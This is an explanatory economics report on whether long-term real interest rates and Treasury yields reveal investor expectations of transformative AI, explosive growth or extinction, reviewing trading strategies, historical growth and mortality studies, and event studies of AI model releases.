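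The argument that accurate beliefs make people rich fails for extinction. As long as humanity survives, people who ignore the hazard and keep saving get richer relative to those who recognize it, even if the hazard is real. Market prices therefore gradually come to reflect more of the beliefs of those who ignore it. If extinction comes, the people who recognized the hazard don't regain any wealth. Investors who foresee a boom, by contrast, can profit and gain influence before it ends.

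### Can believers in near-term AI profit from low rates?

The Mercatus Center interview, recorded in March 2026, covered why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates. People with those expectations may have too little money, or too little of it in bonds, to move rates. But if they are right and the market is wrong, they should be able to profit, and their trades should push yields up.

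Chow and colleagues suggest two strategies to such people, borrowing to spend and selling long-term bonds short, which face different obstacles. A short seller borrows a bond, sells it, and hopes to buy it back at a lower price before returning it. According to Chow and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written publicly that he is or has been short thirty-year government bonds.

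**Borrowing to spend.** This strategy can work even if the market never corrects its mispricing. The borrower doesn't have to spend the money on herself. A philanthropist could lock in a low rate and pay for AI safety research now, which Chow and colleagues call "impatient philanthropy". But few people can borrow as cheaply as a government. Suppose a saver is content with her current spending at the government's rate, and a bank would charge her three percentage points more. The bank loan makes sense only if she believes the risk of extinction is above about 3% a year.

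Someone who takes extinction seriously can avoid the bank's markup by saving less instead of borrowing, but only until her savings run out. If she is wrong about the hazard, she will be poor in old age. She therefore still has reason to plan mainly for survival, since that is when the money will matter. The Euler equation already includes this reasoning, which is why a 2% hazard justifies only a gradual shift in spending.

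**Shorting long bonds.** Chow and colleagues base their trillion-dollar figure on the roughly $17 trillion of US Treasuries that private investors held, which had an average duration of about four years. A duration of four means that a bond's price falls by roughly 4% when its yield rises by one percentage point. A rise of three points would then reduce the value of these bonds by 12%, or $2.04 trillion. Slightly more than half of that loss, or about $1 trillion, would come from bonds with more than ten years to run.

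This is an estimate of bondholders' losses, but short sellers can profit only on the bonds they have sold. If they tried to sell the whole market, yields would rise before they finished. The duration rule also exaggerates large losses, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge when they mention the need for a more exact model. It gives the 60% loss mentioned earlier for a bond fund with a duration of twenty years, but a bond that makes a single payment in twenty years would lose about 44% if its yield rose from 2% to 5%.

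The greater danger is that yields fall first. A short seller has to put up money as security, and the broker demands more when the bet goes badly (a margin call). Suppose a trader shorts $100 of a twenty-year bond that yields 3%, with $20 as security. If the yield drops to 2%, the bond costs about $121.50 to buy back and her $20 is gone. She may have to give up the bet even though she is right about AI. Yields can move this much for reasons unrelated to AI. The US thirty-year real rate rose by two percentage points in 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. A fall of that size would ruin many short sellers.

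Waiting costs money even if yields do not change. The short seller owes the lender of the bond whatever the bond earns, while the cash from the sale earns only the short-term rate. On average, the difference is the term premium. The San Francisco Fed's November 2026 estimate of this premium for ten-year bonds is 1.31%. At that rate, a trader who keeps $100 of them sold short should expect to lose about $1.31 a year, or $13 over a decade. A professional who loses money for several years also has to persuade clients not to withdraw their funds. Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage because they stop investors from correcting a price they know is wrong.

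### Winnings that arrive too late

Sudden extinction would make both gains and losses on a short position irrelevant, so a trader should give that case almost no weight and compare the futures in which money still matters. Suppose her bet gains $40 if yields jump in time and loses $13 if nothing happens for ten years. She sees a 50% chance that everyone dies without warning, a 10% chance that investors recognize the danger first, and a 40% chance that nothing happens. Leaving out the sudden extinction, she has a 20% chance of gaining $40 and an 80% chance of losing $13, for an average loss of $2.40.

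She can therefore be very worried about AI and still sensibly decline the bet, because its average payoff depends more on the chance of a warning than on the chance of extinction. If she thought there was a 20% chance that investors would recognize the danger in time and a 30% chance that nothing would happen, the same bet would gain $8.20 on average.

A boom leaves traders time to profit, but after five years of 30% annual growth an extra dollar is worth only about 27% of what it was worth at the start. A trader who has to wait until growth is well under way therefore profits when she needs the money least, unless she has missed out on the boom.

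### The efficient-market reply

Chow and colleagues answer that markets are usually good at finding information, so low yields should make believers in near-term AI less confident. In their version of the efficient market hypothesis, today's price is almost certainly wrong, but nobody can tell in advance whether it is too high or too low. Anyone who could tell would trade until the opportunity disappeared. Betting against Treasuries is also easy, since even small investors can buy funds that short them. It would be surprising if every large investor had overlooked a mistake worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

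The post gives two examples of market prices that seemed to reflect information the public lacked. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, stock prices appear to have pointed to the company responsible before any official conclusion. After the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, shares in lithium producers rose by 461%, while, by the post's description, shares in producers of other radioactive metals stayed flat. The economist Armen Alchian correctly inferred from this that the bomb used lithium, and the leadership of the RAND Corporation, where he worked, suppressed his paper.

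In both cases, the relevant fact already existed, some people could know it or work it out, and investors could expect to profit fairly soon. The arrival of transformative AI is a future event whose date nobody knows yet, and a trader may have to wait decades for market prices to reflect her forecast. Among forecasts about AI, the efficient-market reply is therefore most convincing for a boom within a few years, because a correct bet would pay off before margin calls and the term premium wiped out the gains.

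This argument is much less convincing for extinction, because nobody can profit from a yield that doesn't reflect a hazard households never notice. A low yield then shows only that people who are not acting on a fear of extinction do most of the spending.

Chow and colleagues also point out that every test of market efficiency depends on a theory of the right price, so it tests the theory as well as the market. If yields stay low while AI advances, investors may doubt that AI will transform the economy, or they may expect it to but not respond as the Ramsey rule predicts.

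## Have real interest rates followed growth and mortal danger in the past?

A low yield is evidence against an approaching boom or extinction only if yields normally rise when investors expect one. There is no past case of 30% growth or human extinction to study, so economists have used ordinary changes in growth and dangers that kill only some people. Some studies test whether people save less when they expect to die sooner, and others test whether bond or stock prices react when expectations change. Many show only that growth and interest rates rose and fell together, which can happen without either causing the other.

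### Growth forecasts and real rates since the 1990s

In the November 2023 version of their paper, Chow and colleagues measured ten-year real rates in two ways. For fourteen countries, they used the yields on inflation-linked bonds. For a much larger group, they took ordinary ten-year yields and subtracted the inflation that professional forecasters expected over the same ten years. They took these inflation forecasts, and the expected growth of GDP and consumption, from surveys by the firm Consensus Economics, which cover 89 countries.

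Some of these governments might not repay, so investors demand a higher yield from them. To remove this part of the yield, Chow and colleagues used the prices of 62 countries' credit default swaps, which insure a lender against default. They assumed that lenders recover 60% of their money after a default. If the insurance costs 1% a year, their formula gives a 22% chance of default within ten years. They then deduct the yearly probability, about 2.2 percentage points, from the yield. That seems too much, because a lender who loses only 40% in a default needs about one extra point of yield to make up for the risk. But the link between growth and real rates kept its sign and stayed significant when they deducted only the price of the insurance.

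The table shows how many percentage points higher the real rate is for each extra point of expected growth. Standard errors are in brackets, and the usual 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

| Comparison | Linked bonds, GDP growth | Linked bonds, consumption growth | Ordinary bonds, GDP growth | Ordinary bonds, consumption growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 (0.08) | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.19 (0.04) | 0.19 (0.04) |
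| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.99 (0.26) | 0.50 (0.22) | 0.42 (0.12) | 0.23 (0.09) |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 (0.15) | 0.44 (0.15) | 0.33 (0.16) | 0.28 (0.15) |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 (0.18) | 0.63 (0.14) | 0.89 (0.22) | 0.82 (0.21) |

All sixteen estimates are positive, and fifteen are statistically significant at the 5% level. The first row compares countries with each other as well as with their own past, so it may partly reflect lasting differences between rich and poor countries. The other rows avoid this problem, and their estimates average 0.53. In the Ramsey rule this number is 1/σ, which would make σ about 1.9, near the top of the range economists consider plausible.

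The link is loose, with changes in expected growth accounting for only 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. Chow and colleagues excluded every case in which expected GDP growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, because their measures of real rates are unreliable in volatile times. When those cases are included, the estimates keep their signs and mostly remain significant. Still, the main results come from small forecast revisions, and the excluded cases are most like a sudden change in the outlook.

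These regressions test whether bond prices follow the expectations of professional forecasters. The results would be much the same if bond traders knew about the forecasts and households did not. The regressions also do not show whether the forecasts influence bond yields or the yields influence the forecasts, since forecasters can see yields when they forecast growth.

Chow and colleagues also found that higher real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada were followed by faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. This suggests that investors partly anticipated the growth. But the ten-year data for the four countries contain only about ten non-overlapping decades, and the four economies tend to boom and slump together.

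A stronger test would use news that changes expected growth and cannot affect interest rates in any other way. Chow and colleagues proposed using new patents, valued with a measure that Leonid Kogan and co-authors derived from stock prices. A run of unusually valuable patents should lead investors to expect faster growth. The introduction to the 2023 version reports that patents raise real rates, but the results section contains only the words "In progress". Low interest rates also raise the value shareholders place on a patent's future profits, which could hide a positive effect of growth on rates.

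### Records that go back further

Economists cared about the link between growth and interest rates well before anyone applied it to AI. Rogoff (2024), in *Debt Supercycle versus Secular Stagnation*, recalls the influential idea that slow productivity growth and aging populations would keep real rates very low for a very long time. The forecast about AI uses the same reasoning, but for faster growth.

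Economists who tested this reasoning on older data found no dependable link between growth and real interest rates. In *Why so low for so long?*, Borio, Disyatat and colleagues (2019) collected ten-year government bond yields from 19 countries between 1870 and 2016, excluding the world wars. To get real rates, they subtracted the inflation that a simple statistical model would have predicted using the previous twenty years of data. The table shows how much they estimate the real rate changes when GDP growth is one percentage point higher and other influences, such as life expectancy and inequality, stay the same. The last column separates the growth that countries had in common from each country's deviation from it.

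| Period | Country's own growth | Growth common to all the countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–2016 | −0.09 (0.04) | 0.01 (0.03) |
| 1870–1913 | 0.00 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.02) |
| 1920–1938 | −0.07 (0.05) | −0.13 (0.06) |
| 1950–1979 | 0.07 (0.07) | 0.21 (0.06) |
| 1980–2016 | 0.03 (0.05) | 0.14 (0.07) |

A country's own growth has no clear positive effect on its real interest rate in any period. Growth that countries share has a positive effect after 1950, as expected if savers can lend abroad. But the effect is missing before 1914, when savers could also lend abroad easily. Borio and colleagues suspect that such unstable relationships are coincidences. In their data, lasting shifts in real rates line up better with changes of monetary regime, such as the end of the gold standard or the adoption of inflation targets.

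*Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of U.S. Safe Real Rates* (Lunsford and West, 2018) compares the short-term U.S. real rate with more than thirty variables, mostly from 1890 to 2016, using ten-year averages to remove the business cycle. GDP growth moved with the real rate after 1950 but not over the whole period. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labor and capital do not explain, moved in the opposite direction to the real rate in both periods. Between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s, for example, productivity growth rose while the real rate fell.

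Growth in hours worked did move with the real rate as expected. That gives little support to the argument about AI, because a larger workforce raises GDP without making each household richer. The statistical evidence is also weak because, as Lunsford and West point out, the period contains only twelve separate decades. With twelve observations, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. They also cite a 2016 study by James Hamilton, West and others, which found that growth and real rates moved together only in some periods.

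The longest series of real interest rates, which the historian Paul Schmelzing compiled from archives, starts in the fourteenth century. He, Kenneth Rogoff and Barbara Rossi concluded that real rates have drifted downward for centuries and that neither productivity nor population convincingly explains the trend. The theory predicts that faster growth raises real rates, yet the Industrial Revolution, the usual comparison for transformative AI, happened during that decline. But growth per person took generations to rise from almost nothing to 1% or 2% a year. At σ = 1, that would have raised real rates by one or two percentage points over more than a century, and other changes could easily have hidden the increase.

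One such change was in default risk. Chow and colleagues suspect that much of the long decline in Schmelzing's real rates reflects governments becoming more reliable borrowers. They note that these rates rise sharply during the Napoleonic Wars, when lenders had good reason to fear default. People may also have become more patient over the centuries, which would lower rates regardless of growth.

### Why the results differ

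The studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Chow and colleagues find a positive link between growth and real rates in data from roughly the last thirty years, and both Borio's group and Lunsford and West find some positive link in the postwar decades. The dispute is mainly about whether that link reflects how interest rates work or a few decades in which growth and real rates both happened to decline. Chow's group uses changes instead of levels, which removes some of the common trend but does not rule out that something else influenced both.

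The growth measures also differ. Savers respond to the growth they expect, but nobody surveyed long-term growth forecasts in 1880, so Borio and colleagues had to use actual annual growth, which is mostly noise as a measure of expected growth. Suppose that expected long-run growth typically varies by half a point, that unpredictable booms and slumps add swings of 2.5 points a year, and that real rates rise one for one with expected growth. A regression on actual annual growth would then give an estimate of about 0.04 instead of 1, and one on ten-year averages would give about 0.29. An estimate close to zero is therefore weak evidence against the Ramsey rule when the growth data are annual.

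This does not explain the negative estimates. A possible explanation is that real rates can also affect growth over a few years, because a central bank slows the economy when it raises them. Borio and colleagues checked for such effects with five- and ten-year averages, and their conclusion did not change. Lunsford and West use ten-year averages throughout and still find a negative relationship between real rates and productivity growth, where theory predicts a positive one.

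Errors in expected inflation probably matter most around the wars. In Lunsford and West's data, the real rate plunges in 1917 and 1946 because their model extrapolates wartime inflation, which many lenders may have expected to end. The Federal Reserve was also holding down Treasury yields for much of the 1940s, so yields could not respond freely to what savers wanted. But inflation errors probably do not explain everything. Borio's group left out the war years and got similar results with short-term rates, for which long-run inflation forecasts do not matter.

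Monetary policy may have more lasting effects on real rates than the theory allows. *Leaning Against Inflation Experiences* (Nagel, 2026) presents a model in which people base their long-run inflation expectations on the inflation they have lived through, and monetary policy responds to those expectations. Investors do not foresee that inflation and short-term real rates will eventually reverse, so long-term real rates move about as much as short-term ones. If this is right, bond investors can also be short-sighted, and real rates can stay high or low for decades for reasons unrelated to growth.

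Gormsen and Lazarus (2025), in *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations*, assume that growth affects real interest rates and estimate how much it explains. They use option prices and long-term forecasts from Consensus Economics to divide the fall in real rates since 1990 into changes in expected growth, changes in uncertainty and a remainder. For the United States, the remainder is about 35% of the fall, so even under their assumption a large part of the trend cannot be attributed to growth or risk. The remainder behaves like a change in investors' patience, though they think money flowing in from abroad is a likelier source.

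Recent changes are no easier to explain. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* that many estimates of the US natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, have risen by about a percentage point since 2020. They call the rise a puzzle. News about government deficits accounts for only about a fifth of the rise in their own estimates, and news about monetary policy or AI accounts for none of it.

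### From 2% growth to 30%

Ordinary variations in growth, of a percentage point or two, do not test how real interest rates would respond to 30% growth. The best evidence for a link between growth and real interest rates comes from revisions of at most half a percentage point to ten-year growth forecasts. A jump in growth from 1% to 30% would be 58 times as large as a half-point revision.

If the relationship stayed the same at that scale, the real rate would rise by almost 7 points even under the smallest estimate for changes, 0.23. Halperin said in the Mercatus Center interview that the thirty-year real rate was 2.75% in March 2026, its highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the historical range.

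But we cannot tell from the historical data whether the relationship would hold in an explosive boom. The data come from economies in which the range of products, inequality and people's concern with status changed slowly, and growth of 30% a year could change all three quickly. The nearest precedents are countries that caught up with richer ones, such as China, which grew by about 10% a year for three decades. Its government tightly controlled interest rates for most of that time, so Chinese rates are a poor guide to what savers would have demanded without those controls.

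### Do people save less when they expect to die sooner?

If extinction risk affects interest rates through saving, people should save less when they expect a shorter life. The best evidence comes from studies in which some people learned about their own chances of survival and others did not. Chow and colleagues review several of these studies, but for most effects they report only the direction, not the size.

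A new AIDS therapy became available in some parts of Malawi before others. Baranov and Kohler (2018) used those differences and found that longer life expectancy led people to save more and spend more on education. Ciancio and co-authors (2020) gave Malawians accurate survival figures to correct their pessimism, and recipients invested more in crops and livestock. Both designs are good at isolating the effect of expecting to live longer, though the therapy also left people healthier and more able to work. Neither can measure the effect on a national interest rate, because the savings of a few rural households are too small to change it.

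People can respond to dangers decades away. Huntington's disease is a hereditary illness that lowers life expectancy to around 60. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) found that people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A student who acts on this news is looking some forty years ahead, much further than the planning horizons of a few months that economists estimate from business-cycle data. The main weakness of this evidence is that the disease also causes disability, which would make a degree less valuable to a carrier even if life expectancy did not change.

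In Sri Lanka, the risk of dying in childbirth fell suddenly between 1946 and 1953. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009) found that years of education rose by 3% for every extra year of life expectancy. The fall in risk was nationwide, but it affected women during their childbearing years, and parents knew about it from ordinary experience.

Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) studied personal beliefs more directly by asking Americans how likely they thought they were to survive. Those who underestimated their chances saved less, even after the economists allowed for income, attitudes to risk and cognitive ability. Young people tended to be too pessimistic. In a model that used these beliefs instead of actual survival rates, the young saved about a quarter less. The beliefs were not randomly assigned, so pessimists may differ from others in ways that also reduce their saving.

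These studies support the assumption that households respond to mortal danger once they know about it. They may overstate the response to extinction risk, because the news was personal and credible, whereas most people hear about AI risk as a disagreement among experts. Bequests have the opposite effect, because people who expect to die still have a reason to save for their heirs, which they would not have if they expected extinction.

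Country-level evidence is much weaker. A longer expected retirement should increase saving and lower real rates. In the data of Borio and colleagues, an extra year of life expectancy goes with a real rate 0.32 percentage points lower after 1980, but 0.47 points higher from 1950 to 1979. Life expectancy rose through nearly all of the period they studied, so it correlates positively with real rates when they trend upward and negatively when they trend downward.

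### Fear of nuclear war

Nuclear war is the closest thing in modern history to a widely recognized risk of extinction. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993), Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod used a 1990 survey of 431 Americans and found that people who feared nuclear war more saved less. Chow and colleagues cite the study as tentative support for their theory, but they reverse the correlation, saying that people who feared war more also saved more.

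This is a fairly weak test of whether households respond, because people who feared war less in 1990, as the Cold War was ending, may also have been more optimistic about their jobs or had more money to save. The effect predicted by the theory should be easy to see. Under logarithmic utility, a household that comes to believe in an extinction hazard of 1% a year spends an additional 1% of its wealth each year, counting future earnings as wealth. If that wealth equals fifteen years of income, its saving falls by 15% of income, which is more than most Americans were saving. A smaller response could mean that people thought war very unlikely, expected to survive it, or did not let the fear influence their budgets.

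Slemrod (1982) and Russett, Cowden and co-authors (1994) compared the US private saving rate during the Cold War with opinion polls about nuclear war and with the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' Doomsday Clock, on which fewer minutes to midnight mean greater danger. Chow and colleagues report positive correlations here as well. A positive correlation between saving and minutes to midnight would support their theory, because people would have saved more when the world seemed safer, and this may be how the signs became confused. Whichever sign is right, these studies show only a correlation. Fear of nuclear war rose and fell just a few times during the Cold War, while taxes, pensions and inflation were also changing how much Americans saved.

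Slemrod (1990) compared 19 rich countries in the 1980s and found that those with more fear of nuclear war tended to save less. With 19 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level, and countries differ in many other ways that affect saving. Chow and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems fair.

### Market prices during the Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Finer (2021) used intelligence assessments that were secret at the time to measure how exposed American companies' headquarters were to those missiles. Shares in the more exposed companies fell further. This is evidence that markets respond to mortal danger, because anything that moved all stocks equally over those few days can't explain the difference between companies.

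But investors who expected everyone to die would have had no reason to prefer a company in Seattle to one in Miami. The gap between companies therefore measures the fear of a disaster that would destroy some cities while others went on trading. Even a full nuclear war might leave survivors, since scientists still disagree about how many people would live through the cold and hunger that followed.

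Burdekin and Siklos (2022) collected daily stock prices from the United States, Canada and Mexico and concluded that investors saw only "a very small risk" of nuclear weapons being used. Their method cannot easily distinguish a small chance of a terrible war from a larger chance of a limited one, because either would lower share prices by a similar amount.

Yields on short-term government debt would be a more direct test of fears of extinction. By the formula for the largest possible rise in a yield, a 10% chance of extinction within three months could add 42 percentage points to the annual yield on a three-month Treasury bill, but only 0.35 points to a thirty-year yield. Treasury bills have never yielded anything close to that. Investors during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 may have thought extinction very unlikely, as Burdekin and Siklos's results suggest. But yields would also have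 stayed low if frightened people had gone on spending and saving as usual for those two weeks.

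## What bond yields have said about AI since 2022

In January 2023, Halperin, Mazlish and Chow argued that low real yields on 30- to 50-year bonds were evidence that markets did not expect transformative AI before those bonds matured. Long-term real yields have risen considerably since then, but AI may account for little of the increase.

### Where long-term real yields stand

The US 30-year real yield rose from a low of −0.44% in November 2021 to 1.6% at the end of 2022, according to Multpl's *30 year real interest rate* (2026). ChatGPT can't account for much of that rise, because OpenAI released it only on November 30, 2022. By December 2025 the yield averaged 2.58%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). On August 20, 2026, the Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973%. TipsWatch's *30-year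 TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) calls this the highest in nearly 25 years, though the Treasury issued no such bonds between 2001 and 2010. The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on December 2, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

The current 30-year real yield fits very different beliefs about AI, depending on what we think the yield would have been without AI. It rose by about 1.4 percentage points between the end of 2022 and August 2026. If the prospect of explosive growth or extinction caused the whole rise, investors must have raised the probability of such an event within thirty years from zero to at least 34%, by the formula for the largest possible rise in a yield. But the simulation in the 2023 forum post gave a 30-year real rate of 2.8% without transformative AI. The August yield is less than 0.2 points above that, and a probability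 of about 5% would be enough to explain the gap.

Treasury yields across maturities do not suggest that investors expect a distant boom. EconoTimes gives a two-year yield of 4.86% and a ten-year yield of 5.07%. The San Francisco Fed estimated in November that investors expected short-term rates to average only 3.72% over ten years. Investors seem to expect those rates to fall, whereas a boom in the 2030s would raise them. These are nominal rates, so lower expected inflation may account for part of the expected decline.

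Most explanations for the rise in yields in 2026 concern inflation and monetary policy. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) shows that the increase in the ten-year yield since late February came mostly from real yields. TipsWatch attributes the higher real yields mainly to an inflation shock. In EconoTimes' *Brooks Warns Rising U.S. Real Yields Could Push Economy Toward Recession* (2026), the economist Robin Brooks points to higher nominal yields and to lower expected inflation as oil prices changed. A real yield is roughly the nominal yield minus expected inflation, so this doesn't explain why nominal yields rose.

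Long-term yields also move a lot within weeks. The nominal 30-year yield fell from 5.664% on October 5 to 5.295% on November 23, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). This drop of 0.369 percentage points is slightly larger than the amount a 10% chance of extinction within thirty years could add to the yield.

### AI, public debt and the natural rate

To find out what had raised the natural rate, Christensen and Rudebusch looked at days with relevant news. They used four statistical models of Treasury prices, each of which removes an estimated term premium and gives the short-term real rate investors expect five to ten years ahead. They added up the changes in these estimates over three-day windows surrounding 52 pieces of news about government budgets, 26 AI model release dates, and the Federal Reserve's policy meetings.

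The table shows how much the estimates changed between their lows in 2020 or 2021 and September 2025, in percentage points.

| Days included | Average of the four estimates | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All days | +1.16 | +0.96 to +1.47 |
| Around budget news | +0.23 | +0.17 to +0.34 |
| Around AI releases | −0.28 | −0.35 to −0.23 |
| Around Federal Reserve meetings | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.06 |

The natural rate fell by 0.28 points around all this news and rose by about 1.4 points on other days, leaving aside a few overlapping windows. The increase around budget news is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and Christensen and Rudebusch think their broad choice of dates probably overstates it. The average daily decline around AI releases is significant at the 10% level for three of the four estimates.

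Public debt seems to have affected yields more than it affected the natural rate. The ten-year nominal yield rose by about 0.65 points around budget news, so investors may have demanded a larger premium for holding government bonds without expecting much higher short-term real rates. The fall in yields around AI releases also seems to come partly from premiums. The real yield for years five to ten fell by about 0.63 points around those releases, but the estimated natural rate for those years fell by less than half as much.

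A 2025 study by Hillenbrand found that nearly all of the long decline in ten-year yields before 2020 happened in the three days around each Federal Reserve meeting. Investors might likewise take in news about AI only when the Fed prompts them to think about the long run. But since 2020 the natural rate has also fallen around those meetings, so they don't account for its overall rise.

The study's three-day windows miss gradual changes in beliefs, for example as companies report how they use AI, and its data end before the rise in yields in 2026. Christensen and Rudebusch note that the natural rate appears to have risen in many countries, which makes global causes more likely than US budgets. Trade barriers and political tensions, for instance, may have made savers less willing to lend abroad.

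### Yields around thirty release dates

To study AI news in more detail, Andrews and Farboodi collected the dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released major new versions of their main models between November 2022 and December 2025. These four laboratories appeared most consistently near the top of Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The sample has 31 releases on 30 dates, because GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on the same day. More than half of the dates are in 2025.

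Investors learn from a model release what current models can do and how fast the technology is improving. Because a release is less directly about money than an earnings report, it is a cleaner test of beliefs about AI. Some outsiders try new models early, so Andrews and Farboodi used a window from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it, about twelve weeks in all.

Bond yields fell when new AI models were released and stayed lower for the following six weeks. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. Inflation-linked yields fell as well as ordinary ones. The Ramsey rule predicts the opposite if new models make investors expect faster growth or a greater danger of extinction.

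Measuring the effect of one release is difficult because the windows overlap. Thirty windows of 61 trading days contain 1,830 days in total, more than twice as many as the bond market was open during the period. Andrews and Farboodi therefore treated each day's change in a yield as the sum of the effects of every release nearby:

change in yield on day t = Σ a(t − release date) + other news

For example, a(5) is the average effect five trading days after a release, and the sum of a(−30) through a(30) is the total effect. A day that falls five days after one release and ten days before another counts toward both a(5) and a(−10). The method assumes that every release has the same effect and that overlapping effects add together, which is a strong assumption for models as different as GPT-4 and Grok 4.1.

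### Could it be chance?

Bond yields move every day for many reasons, so some sets of 30 dates will show a decline by chance. Andrews and Farboodi used two methods to estimate how often this happens. In one, a permutation test, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases, and counted how many sets showed a change at least as extreme as the real one. This comparison is fair if the laboratories' timing within each year was effectively random.

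Release dates may not be independent of one another, since a laboratory can rush out a model because a rival has just released one. The time-shift test allows for this by keeping the real release dates and shifting the yield data relative to them, by up to 199 trading days in either direction. It assumes instead that yields behaved in much the same way throughout the period. It also needs many months of data after the last release it includes, so it can use only 22 of the 30 dates.

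Each p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect. Andrews and Farboodi corrected the p-values because they tested many maturities, any of which could have shown a decline by chance.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days each side | Permutation, 30 days each side | Time shift, 15 days each side | Time shift, 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
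| All 30 dates | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 17 dates around which forecasters expected general AI sooner | 0.007 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 13 dates around which they expected it later | 0.98 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For all releases together, the evidence is moderate with the shorter windows and weak with the longer ones. The ten-year Treasury yield has a p-value of 0.04 even with 30 days on each side of a release, but only under the permutation test and before the correction.

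### Good and bad news about AI progress

The last two rows of the table use forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The forecasts are for when a single AI system will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, show general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. Andrews and Farboodi classified a release as good news about the speed of progress if the median predicted date moved earlier in the weeks around it.

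The declines came mainly around the 17 releases with good news. Around the other 13, yields did not change by more than chance would explain. But 13 releases may be too few to detect a real effect, so this comparison alone does not show that the two groups differ. A more direct test compares how far the forecast moved at each release with how far yields moved. Using 15 days on each side of a release, the rank correlation is 0.61 for the ten-year inflation-linked yield, meaning that yields tended to fall more when general AI seemed to come closer. Using 30 days on each side, it is 0.22, which could easily be chance.

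Yields fell on good news but, oddly, did not rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not really bad. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 releases and still rose by 0.5 points around the other 13. But the probability had passed 95% by the fall of 2023 and could hardly rise further, so these averages come almost entirely from the first few releases.

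### Comparing ordinary and inflation-linked bonds

A fall in yields could simply mean that investors thought extinction or unlimited abundance had become less likely. Andrews and Farboodi tested this by applying their price-ratio method to an ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-linked bond that pay on the same date.

If the chance of extinction before both bonds mature falls from 10% to 5%, for example, both prices rise by 5.6% and the ratio stays the same. If y is the ordinary yield, r the inflation-linked yield and h the number of years until payment, the ratio is

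((1 + y)/(1 + r))^(−h)

Around the releases, this ratio rose for bonds of nine years or more, with stronger statistical evidence at longer maturities. The probability of extinction or unlimited abundance therefore can't be the only thing that changed. The rise suggests that investors also came to expect lower long-run inflation.

Less fear of extinction could still explain the whole fall in inflation-linked yields, because a separate drop in expected inflation would be enough to raise the ratio.

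### The implied changes in beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi used a simple model to work out how much beliefs would have to change to explain the decline. It treats the economy as a single consumer who can insure against every risk, and assumes that AI affects growth only after ten years. The relevant interest rate is then the real rate that today's prices imply for a period of n years starting ten years from now. It changes by approximately

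γ × (change in expected growth) + (change in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome) − (γ²/2) × n × (change in the variance of growth)

Here γ measures aversion to risk and equals 1/σ in this kind of model. An extreme outcome is either extinction or an abundance that makes money useless. Only the last term depends on n, so greater uncertainty about growth would lower the rate more for longer periods. The actual decline was about 0.098 percentage points per release and hardly varied with n, so greater uncertainty does not seem to be the reason for it.

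If the drop reflects only extreme outcomes, investors lowered their yearly probability of such outcomes by 0.098 points per release. If it reflects only growth, and γ is 2, they lowered their forecast of annual growth by half as much, or 0.049 points. The drop could also reflect both.

If we add up these small numbers over 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 points a year, most of a rich country's normal growth, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points. For the probability to fall that far, investors would have had to start with at least 2.93% a year, or 59% over thirty years, in late 2022, when 30-year real yields were below 2%. Long-term real yields rose by about a point between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, so something else would have had to push them up by about four points.

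Andrews and Farboodi find the numbers surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible. In reality, people cannot insure against every risk, and the people who buy Treasury bonds may not be the ones who gain from AI. They also discuss other models in which yields fall even though investors expect faster growth, for example because AI makes wealthy savers richer or government debt safer. They conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but that they can't tell from their data which changes in beliefs caused yields to fall.

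### How sturdy the result is

With only thirty dates, a few unusual ones could produce the pattern. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-4 and Claude four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Andrews and Farboodi recalculated the results, leaving out each possible set of one, two or three dates in turn. The decline around good-news releases always remained, but it lost statistical significance when they dropped certain pairs or trios.

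They also controlled for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of economic news, and the decline remained significant at longer maturities. The same was true when they drew the random dates only from days with other scheduled events, such as Fed meetings, inflation reports or technology conferences. Yields fell around good-news releases in each part of the sample, but the first part contains only five such releases and the second only three.

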